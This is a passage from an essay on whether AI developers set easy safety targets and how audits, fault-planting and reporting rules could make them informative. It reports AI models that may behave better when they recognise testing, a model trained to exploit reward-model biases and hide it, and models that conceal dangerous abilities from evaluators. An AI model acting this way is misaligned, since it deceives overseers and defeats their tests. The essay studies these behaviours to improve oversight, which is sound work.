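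Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name does not reliably predict how its models behave. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Cheating by agents would fall mostly under misalignment, and an outside test can be especially informative where a developer's own commitments are least settled.

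No one can conclude that developers had been hiding bad results behind easy tests without comparing how a developer's models do on tests it chose with how they do on similar tests it did not choose. For OpenAI, the two sets of results roughly agree. The company reported in September that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and OpenAI's next model came first in Gray Swan's test. The comparison would be most interesting for the models at the bottom of the table.

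The tracker's results also call for caution. Gray Swan tests models' security in collaboration with OpenAI, so it has a working relationship with the developer that did best. Its list of changes includes adding a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that another AI developer may have had some part in the benchmark. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, so the 0.8% rate could mean either that the model rarely cheats or only that it rarely cheats when it thinks someone is checking.

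### Who chose the test, and what a bad result would cost

These cases show that tests chosen by the developer aren't always easy. OpenAI chose the cyber evaluations that put Astra over the Critical threshold and the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 failed. The stakes were high, since few results harm a developer more than one that leads it to cancel a launch, but that alone didn't make the tests easy.

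Most of the easy passes are in biology, where nobody knows what score would indicate danger. OpenAI consulted outside experts, described the resulting thresholds as indicative, and replaced two tests that its model was passing easily. This looks more like immature science than a search for safe targets. In cybersecurity, the older tests stopped being useful because models became too capable for them. The science is easier there because an attack on a browser either works or doesn't, and OpenAI reached a clear and unwelcome conclusion.

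The best evidence for compliance pressure is the 2025 reports that Stein-Perlman criticised for weak elicitation and unexplained conclusions. Both faults made it easier to say that a model was below a threshold. But the reports appeared before California's law took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules, so any pressure would have had to come from the companies' own commitments. The GPT-6 Astra card, which came after both changes, has fuller explanations. The critics would predict the opposite if enforcement made developers more guarded, but one card from one company can't establish a trend.

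How readily a developer acknowledges or fixes a problem may depend more on how difficult it is to respond than on who chose the test. OpenAI could acknowledge that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity because it could limit access and still sell the model. It could also act quickly when an outsider found a problem that was easy to fix. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes SecureBio's test of an early version with one layer of protection switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported this, and before the public release OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

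None of these examples involves a dangerous capability that safeguards could not contain. Suppose a future model scored 0.80 on the coronavirus test and OpenAI had no protection it trusted. The company could withhold the model or decide that the indicative threshold, based on a survey of 14 experts, had been too low. Either choice might be defensible, and because the threshold has no stated consequence, a reader of today's card can't tell which to expect.

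## Do outside auditors correct easy targets or approve them?

If a future model scored 0.80 on OpenAI's coronavirus test, an outside auditor could help decide whether the company should act on the score or discard the threshold. But "audit" refers to several jobs, and in most of them the auditor would have no reason to comment on the threshold.

### Three jobs called auditing

xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty shows the difference. Its 2025 framework accepts a model that lies just under half the time on the MASK test. Suppose that xAI's next model lies 49% of the time and that the company lets in three outsiders.

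A compliance reviewer checks whether xAI ran the test it promised to run and whether the result was below 50%. Both are true, so she signs a clean report. A model tester examines the model itself. If his contract requires him to rerun MASK, he will also get about 49% and confirm the company's figure. If he can choose his own tests, he may find that the model lies far more when it reports on its own work. An adequacy reviewer assesses whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if xAI followed it exactly, so she has to ask why the limit is 50%.

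The compliance reviewer has approved an easy target without making a mistake. How useful her work is to a reader depends on the target. Take the lenient and discriminating tests described earlier, with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose that an unaudited company would report half of its failures as passes, and that a perfect compliance review would prevent this.

| Test | Chance of danger after a reported pass, no audit | Chance of danger after a pass that the reviewer confirms |
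|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Discriminating | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The review of the discriminating test lowers the chance of danger by about ten percentage points, compared with less than one for the review of the lenient test. Yet the reviewer of the lenient test may have worked just as hard, and the company can advertise the same clean report.

### What a compliance review can and cannot catch

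In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how such reviews could work, but deliberately leave to other research whether the frameworks are adequate. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission compliance reviews.

They expect companies to keep more of their promises if an outsider will check. They cite research in other fields showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. An audit also gives a company's board an account that does not come from the managers responsible.

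Audit reports could also benefit a company's rivals. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so a credible report that a competitor is keeping its promises might weaken one excuse for relaxing safeguards. But the report would cover only what the competitor had promised, and a company with an undemanding framework could get a perfect report.

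The reviews also carry risks. Reviewers see sensitive information and might leak or misuse it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access banking data that Capital One had stored there. Reviews take up managers' time, and because some of the cost is the same for any company, small developers may find them too expensive. Staff may say less when they know a reviewer is listening. A mistaken review could damage a company's reputation or give everyone a false sense of security.

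Other industries reduce these risks by, for example, logging every file a reviewer opens or keeping the most sensitive documents in a guarded room. A company can also reduce them by asking for a less thorough review. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for a review, and the table compares the lowest with the highest. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

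| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the subject |
| What do they look at? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts | Those documents, internal reports, evidence of daily practice, and the models and systems themselves |
| What do they check against? | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls drawn from the framework |
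| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| What happens if the company has broken its framework? | It delays nothing | It delays certain work until it complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A company that took the minimalist option throughout could truthfully announce that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed its compliance. The review itself would be an easy target, because the company could say this whether the firm had found perfect compliance or widespread failure.

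A more thorough compliance review can expose some easy targets, because the reviewer has to turn the framework into a list of things she can check. If the company promises "appropriate" elicitation, she must decide how many attempts and which tools are enough. If she can't think of anything that would break the promise, she can tell the board that it is empty. But this works only for targets that are easy because they are vague. xAI's limit is clear, so she would add it to her list without discovering that it is easy to meet.

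Reviews could also make frameworks weaker over time, because a company that expects a strict reviewer has one more reason to promise less. Homewood and colleagues' evidence that people perform better before an audit concerns how they carry out their tasks, not what they would promise if they could write the audit criteria themselves.

### Assurance levels and the auditor's own criteria

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader role for auditors that combines all three kinds of audit. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because weak security or poor decisions can cause harm even when every released model does well on its tests.

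The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly what a particular system is like | The best current practice; the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
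| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | More about risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Few untested assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and processes; at AAL-4, also that the company has not seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This could include access to a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Outside reviewers with deep access have already found gaps in a company's internal safeguards.

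More assurance does not make a target more informative. An AAL-4 auditor could be certain that xAI's model lied 49% of the time and that nobody had tampered with the result, but the limit would be just as lenient. For easy targets, the more important recommendation is to let auditors define their own metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

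They also want each audit report to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions stop being true, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. This addresses a different problem from the lenient limit, since the results of a demanding test can also go out of date.

An auditor who can choose the criteria might still choose easy ones, particularly if she hopes the company will hire her again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable opinion. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an oversight body like the one for auditors of listed companies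 in the United States.

Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, which Homewood and colleagues list as possible reviewers. But their case for independence does not depend only on their own word, because researchers have run an experiment on what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

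### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards, get recertified every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably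 skipping some measurements.

With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants and changed how their audits worked:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
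- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system. The auditors there did not expect this, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they thought nobody would check their work.

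The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the re-check readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it when re-checked.

These figures show that the audit reports were nearly worthless as evidence about particles, even though certified professionals had signed them. Before reading a report, the regulator should have put the chance that a plant was over the limit at 59%. After reading that the plant was within the limit, it should have put that chance between 56% and 63%, regardless of how the two sets of readings matched up from plant to plant.

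The true readings did not bunch just below the limit as the reported ones did, which counts against two innocent or partly innocent explanations that Duflo and colleagues considered. One was that plants cleaned up just enough to satisfy the law, to save money. The other was that industry persuaded the authorities to set the limit where plants could narrowly meet it, which would have made it something like an easy target. In either case, the true readings would have bunched there too. Some true readings were far below the limit, and the researchers suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report narrow compliance by default than to measure and document a very clean plant.

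The reform made the reports much more accurate. Under the old system, the share of readings reported as legal, across all pollutants, was about 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the re-checks. The reform cut this gap by about 23 points, or 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the reformed auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

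Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution where the reform applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The effect on pollution itself was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the reform had applied. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, depending on where they set the cap.

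The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

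The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't separate the effects of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't run a separate randomised test of it. They doubted that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an unchecked auditor could have just kept the money. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

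### What the Gujarat reform would do for AI audits

Duflo and colleagues believed that every market for outside audits had the same conflict of interest, and said that in every one they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The same conflict arises when an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor. Their experiment is the best evidence discussed here that changing this arrangement can make auditors more honest, though it covered only small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state.

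But the auditors in Gujarat were falsifying results against a limit that was set by law and that many plants exceeded, so the limit was an informative target. An AI company usually sets its own target, and if the target is easy, the company has no need for a false report. If the reform applied to xAI, a randomly assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee would accurately report that the model lied 49% of the time, and the model would still pass.

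The reform also needs a correct answer to check the auditor against. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney, and a second evaluator can rerun the same test on the same model. It is harder to check an auditor's judgment of whether a framework is adequate, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a 50% limit is too lenient, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. This makes it difficult to pay auditors according to how well they judge a framework, unless someone plants a known fault for them to find.

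Bonuses for accuracy could even push auditors towards their own easy targets. An auditor who is paid more when re-checks match her findings has a reason to spend more time on what a re-checker can measure, such as a benchmark score, and less on whether the benchmark matters. Gasper's "tunnel vision" would then affect the auditor as well as the project.

Random assignment may also be harder to arrange for AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and each visit for an environmental audit takes about a day. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's models and security. Duflo and colleagues recognised this problem for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggested longer assignments in such cases. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

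### New York City's hiring-software audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some AI systems that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a system only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year, and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. The system doesn't have to do well in the audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In Buch and colleagues' terms, the requirement is an action target.

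*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave many details to auditors, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out particular periods of historical data as long as they disclose the choice in the report. A careful auditor could use this freedom to investigate thoroughly, but a lenient one could do the minimum.

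Few employers posted anything at all. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers.

| What the investigators looked for | Employers that had posted it | Share of the 391 |
|---|---|---|
| An audit report | 18 | 4.6% |
| A notice to candidates | 13 | 3.3% |

An employer that posted no audit might have broken the law, might not have used such a tool, or might have concluded that the law did not cover the way it used one. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers make that judgement themselves. The public can't tell from a missing audit which explanation is right.

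Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They also note that critics of the audits, including some auditors who carried them out, do not regard them as full evaluations of the tools.

The published audits may give too favourable a picture, because an employer that dislikes its result can stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applies. Dropping the tool would be a success for the law and reconsidering coverage would be an evasion, but in both cases the bad result might never become public.

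The city did little to find out which employers were evading the law. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced it between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the responsible city department had missed. The department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

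The comptroller's review independently repeated the city department's check, just as the engineering colleges repeated the work of Gujarat's auditors. In both cases, the first results looked reassuring until the second check. If the city had judged the law by its own department's results, it would have concluded that nearly all of the 32 companies were complying.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. That is closer to examining whether the tools do harm, although many people whom hiring software might treat unfairly never become employees.

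New York's experience is only a partial guide to AI safety audits. Thousands of employers can escape notice more easily than half a dozen famous AI companies, and none of those companies could plausibly claim not to use AI. But a developer may still choose which of its models, controls and risks an auditor examines, so it could publish an audit that omits the areas where it expects trouble, much as an employer in New York could decide that its tool was outside the law.

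### The White House accord

The White House accord leaves even more to the companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord's terms for outside evaluation as broad and reports that the administration announced no way to enforce them. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) write in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other".

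In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed on dates for some first steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column uses Buch and colleagues' categories.

| Deadline | Commitment | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Form |
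| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Form |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Action |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Form |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet as a committee and check compliance | Action |

None of the five is a function target. A company keeps the promise about auditors by signing a contract, and Stan notes that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors' work. The promise about the board committee is even easier to keep, since a company could keep it just by aiming to hold the meeting, even if the meeting never took place.

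Easy first steps can be reasonable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start, and a company must hire an auditor before it can be audited. With only six signatories and a public deadline, a company that failed to hire one would also stand out, as a developer with no safety framework once did. But if all six meet the deadline, having an auditor will not distinguish any of them from the others.

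The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor could tell a company that its draft standards are too weak before the company commits to them. But she could also end up helping to write the standards and then checking whether the company meets them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that readers should question an evaluator's objectivity if the same firm helped to design the controls under review.

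Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. She complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor asks for rules for the profession in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them.

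Both have something to gain from rules on qualifications, which would favour established firms like Schellman, which already offers accredited AI audits, and could keep out cheaper competitors. But the Gujarat experiment supports the complaint about undercutting, since audits there sold for less than an honest audit cost to carry out. It gives less support to accreditation as a remedy, because the auditors already had official certificates.

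As Desai describes the accord, outsiders are asked to assess whether a company's controls work. Depending on what "work" means, this may be more demanding than a compliance review, which could check only whether the controls exist. If a company's minimum standard is a dishonesty rate below 50%, a control that holds the rate at 49% works. An auditor could object only if her contract let her judge the standard as well as the control.

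An auditor also needs enough evidence to form an opinion and enough freedom to publish an unwelcome one. Desai asks for both, and wants reports to state what the auditor did and did not examine. The accord apparently guarantees none of this, though its independent board committee would at least see the findings. The committee could respond to a critical report by demanding changes without embarrassing the company publicly, and some companies may give an auditor more access if the findings stay private. But customers and regulators would then have to trust that the committee had read the report and acted on it.

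A company will have kept its promise on 1 January 2027 whether it has hired an auditor to read its policies or given one access to its models, records and staff. Outsiders will know which it did only if it discloses what it asked the auditor to do.

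## Rules for setting and testing targets that keep them informative

An auditor whom the company neither chose nor pays can make its reports more honest, but an easy target will still be uninformative. To make targets informative, regulators would need rules for how companies set and test them. Economists, aid specialists and AI researchers have suggested several, and another comes from aviation.

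### Paying for an honest promise

In 1971 the Soviet Union began changing how it paid factory bonuses. Under the old system, a manager benefited from persuading the planners that his factory could produce little, because they would then set a low target. Under the new one, the factory could choose a higher or lower target than the planners had suggested, and its bonus depended partly on that choice. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out how a sensible manager would respond.

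The factory earns b for each unit it promises. It earns a for each unit it makes above the promise and loses c for each unit it falls short:

bonus = b × promise + a × (output − promise), if output meets or beats the promise

bonus = b × promise − c × (promise − output), if output falls short

There is also a fixed sum, which doesn't affect the manager's choice. The scheme works only if a < b < c. A factory that hides its capacity then earns a instead of b on each extra unit, and one that promises too much loses c on each missing unit, which is more than the b it gained by promising it.

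Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and c is 3, and the factory knows it will make 10 units. It earns a bonus of 20 if it promises 10, but only 18 if it promises 8 or 12. The table also shows its average bonus if output is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12.

| Promise | Output certain to be 10 | Output 8, 10 or 12 | Output 8, 10 or 12, and c raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
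| 12 | 18 | 18 | 14 |

Promising one more unit earns the factory b − a if it makes that unit and costs it c − b if it doesn't. The manager should therefore raise the promise until the chance of falling short reaches (b − a)/(c − a). With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, that chance is one half, so the best promise is the median forecast. A heavy enough penalty for falling short produces easy targets, even in a scheme designed to prevent them. If c rises to 5, the chance falls to a quarter, and the manager in the table promises 8 units, which he is sure to deliver. If c were 20, he would accept only about a 5% chance of failure.

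Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Some factories were reportedly having trouble understanding it. He expected cautious managers to promise less than his formula implied. He also expected a weaker ratchet effect to remain, because planners meant to fix the terms for five years but could still use good results against a factory later. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides, attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect. The scheme also rewards accurate forecasts of whatever the planners measure, so an environment agency could earn its full bonus by honestly forecasting how many laboratories it would open.

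AI developers that sign the European code already have to make one suitable forecast. According to the European Commission text, they must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. A regulator could score these forecasts, for example by giving 9 penalty points for each month a model reaches the tier before the forecast date and 1 for each month after it. A developer would then do best to forecast the date by which it sees a 10% chance of reaching the tier. That forecast would be conservative in the engineer's sense, because the warning would probably come early.

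However, the developer can also influence the result it forecasts. Weitzman noted that a factory might work harder to reach its promised output, which would help planners by making supplies more predictable. But an AI developer that had forecast that it would have no dangerous model before July could make the forecast look correct by putting less effort into elicitation until then. An outside evaluator would therefore have to produce the scores used to check the forecast.

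The points would also need to matter to the developer. The code offers a possible way to do this, since it lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as an example of what a safety margin should take into account. If a developer treats a score of 50% as dangerous and its forecasts of test scores have missed by 10 points on average, a regulator could require its next model to score below 40%. The limit would rise as the developer's forecasts improved. This idea is untested, and a developer might still care less about a 10-point margin than about releasing on time.

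### Planting faults to test the evaluators

An accurate forecast of a test score doesn't show whether the test would catch a dangerous model. Checking that requires models known to be dangerous. Researchers can make one, called a *model organism*, by training a fault into a model. They then give it to evaluators who don't know what the fault is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know what a model's true faults are and can't easily control for other influences.

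If evaluators miss a share m of all faults, their chance of finding 30 independent faults in a row is (1 − m)³⁰, or about 4% when m is 10%. Evaluators who find all 30 can therefore be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 10% of faults like these. At the same confidence level, finding 10 out of 10 would put the upper limit on their miss rate at 26%, and finding 300 out of 300 would put it at 1%. The discriminating test described earlier let through 10% of dangerous models, so a company could show that its own test was about that sensitive by planting 30 faults and finding them all.

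The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to work out how many separate opinions a panel of auditors provides when its members tend to miss the same things:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their misses. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. The same formula roughly applies to one evaluator looking for many faults that researchers planted in similar ways. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 faults count as about eight independent ones, and an evaluator who finds them all could still have a miss rate as high as about 32%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two, and the miss rate could be almost 80%.

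Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early trial of this kind in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then looked for the hidden aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Few outside auditors can expect such access. Four attempts to find a single fault are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

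Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by planting 14 behaviours in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, producing 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

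| Models and tools | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| All models, ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The models that were easiest for the investigator had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. No tool improved the investigator's success on the hardest group by more than about two percentage points. Some tools did harm, including one that pushed models towards honesty but often made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

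At these rates, a clean audit may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and auditors clear 80% of safe models. If they miss 42% of dangerous ones, as the investigator did with its best tool, a clean result lowers the chance to about 12%. If they miss 78%, as it did with the hardest group, the chance stays at almost 20%. The 80% figure is an assumption, because every model in the experiment had a planted fault and so there were no safe models to test. An investigator that flagged every model would never miss a dangerous one, so evaluators should include unaltered models and report false alarms as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want audit reports to give a false-alarm rate wherever someone has measured it.

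The experiment also contains fewer independent trials than the 896 runs per tool suggest, because those runs covered only 14 behaviours. Even if an investigator found all 14 every time, and they were a fair sample of possible faults, its miss rate on new behaviours could still be as high as 19%.

It is harder to tell whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural fault might be more diffuse. Planting can also make a fault artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general conversation, and some answered yes or no without explanation. After Wang and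 colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, one tool for reading a model's internal activity got better at recovering the rules, especially in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

The three also planted faults that a medical model might absorb from its training data, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women or recommend low doses for Asian patients. Realistic faults are a better guide than arbitrary quirks, but nobody can check how closely they match undiscovered ones.

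The most useful model organism for testing dangerous-ability evaluations is one that hides such an ability. If evaluators can't bring the ability out, the low scores they report for other models deserve less trust. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which evaluators who could only converse with such models failed to identify them. An outsider should plant the faults, because a developer could choose ones its evaluators were sure to find, which would make the check another easy target. The gap between 51% and 22% shows how much the choice of fault matters.

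### Measuring function, then measuring it again

Planted faults can turn a form target into a function target. A company meets the form target by having a system that monitors its AI agents, and meets the function target if that system catches, say, 27 of 30 attacks that an outsider stages. Buch and colleagues recommend function indicators for aid, provided the indicators leave a government free to choose how it gets the result. Buch and colleagues also want donors to watch for "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of successful institutions to hide that its own don't work.

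The European code contains both kinds of target. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, which is an action, and anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns, which is much closer to a function. A company could easily tell workers about the policy every year while they stayed silent. The code also attaches a legal benefit to some form targets. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it fills certain roles, such as a board committee for oversight and an executive who monitors risk but doesn't run research or products.

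The World Bank data give good reason to measure results again after a project ends. Function targets had done almost as well as form targets when projects ended, but far more of their results had faded when researchers checked later.

Aid researchers struggle to re-measure past results because later figures are often hard to find. An AI developer can do it more easily if it keeps its old models. Suppose a model scored 20% on a dangerous task at release and 45% a year later, when evaluators had better tools. The developer would learn that its first test had understated the model's ability by 25 points, and could leave a wider margin for the next test. Retesting comes too late to prevent the first release, but it can show whether the company's safety margins have been wide enough.

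Under the code, a company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Better evaluation methods can also trigger an update, but only if the company recognises that they seriously undermine the original assessment. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an established one. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

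Function targets don't suit every case. A programme that hands out iodine can count the pills because trials have linked them to fewer deaths, and Honig thinks tight control of outputs may work well in predictable settings. Penalties could also lead a company to accept a function target but make it very easy to meet, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty.

### Reporting results against the old target

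Requiring a company that changes a target to report its results against both the old and new versions would keep it from hiding a failure by moving the target. Suppose a company raises its danger line from 50% to 70%, and its next model scores 60%. The company can truthfully report that the model is below the line, but the result against the old line would show readers that this is only because the line moved. Similarly, a DFID team that cut its target from training 10,000 farmers to training 6,000, and then trained 6,000, would report 100% of the new target and 60% of the old one.

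A good revision log contains the target's old and new wording, the date, the reason for the change, and at least one result measured under both versions. OpenAI came close to this when it replaced two biology tests and published GPT-6 Astra's scores on both the old tests and the new ones, so readers could see that the change had not turned a failure into a pass.

When a company changes its framework or a model report, the code requires a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and date. The AI Office must receive the full framework within five business days, but the public may get only a summary. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish the new version and their reasons for the change. Neither requires a company to show how its next model would have done under the old rules.

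The evidence for logs is mostly that readers can use them. Anthropic's log let readers follow the changes to its thresholds, and DFID's record of changes let them find targets that teams had cut. But DFID's experience doesn't show whether a log discourages such cuts. A log may also reveal little when the old target was too vague to measure. And it could discourage useful corrections if staff fear that a change will look like an admission of error, a fear Gasper found at Germany's aid agency.

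### Separating lessons from penalties

Aviation reduces this fear through confidential reporting. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent record of violations can't use it.

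The waiver gives people a reason to report only if they might otherwise face a penalty. A company with a 10% chance of being caught and a possible fine of $1 million would save $100,000 on average by reporting, but it would save nothing if regulators never caught anyone. A confidential reporting system therefore needs enforcement alongside it.

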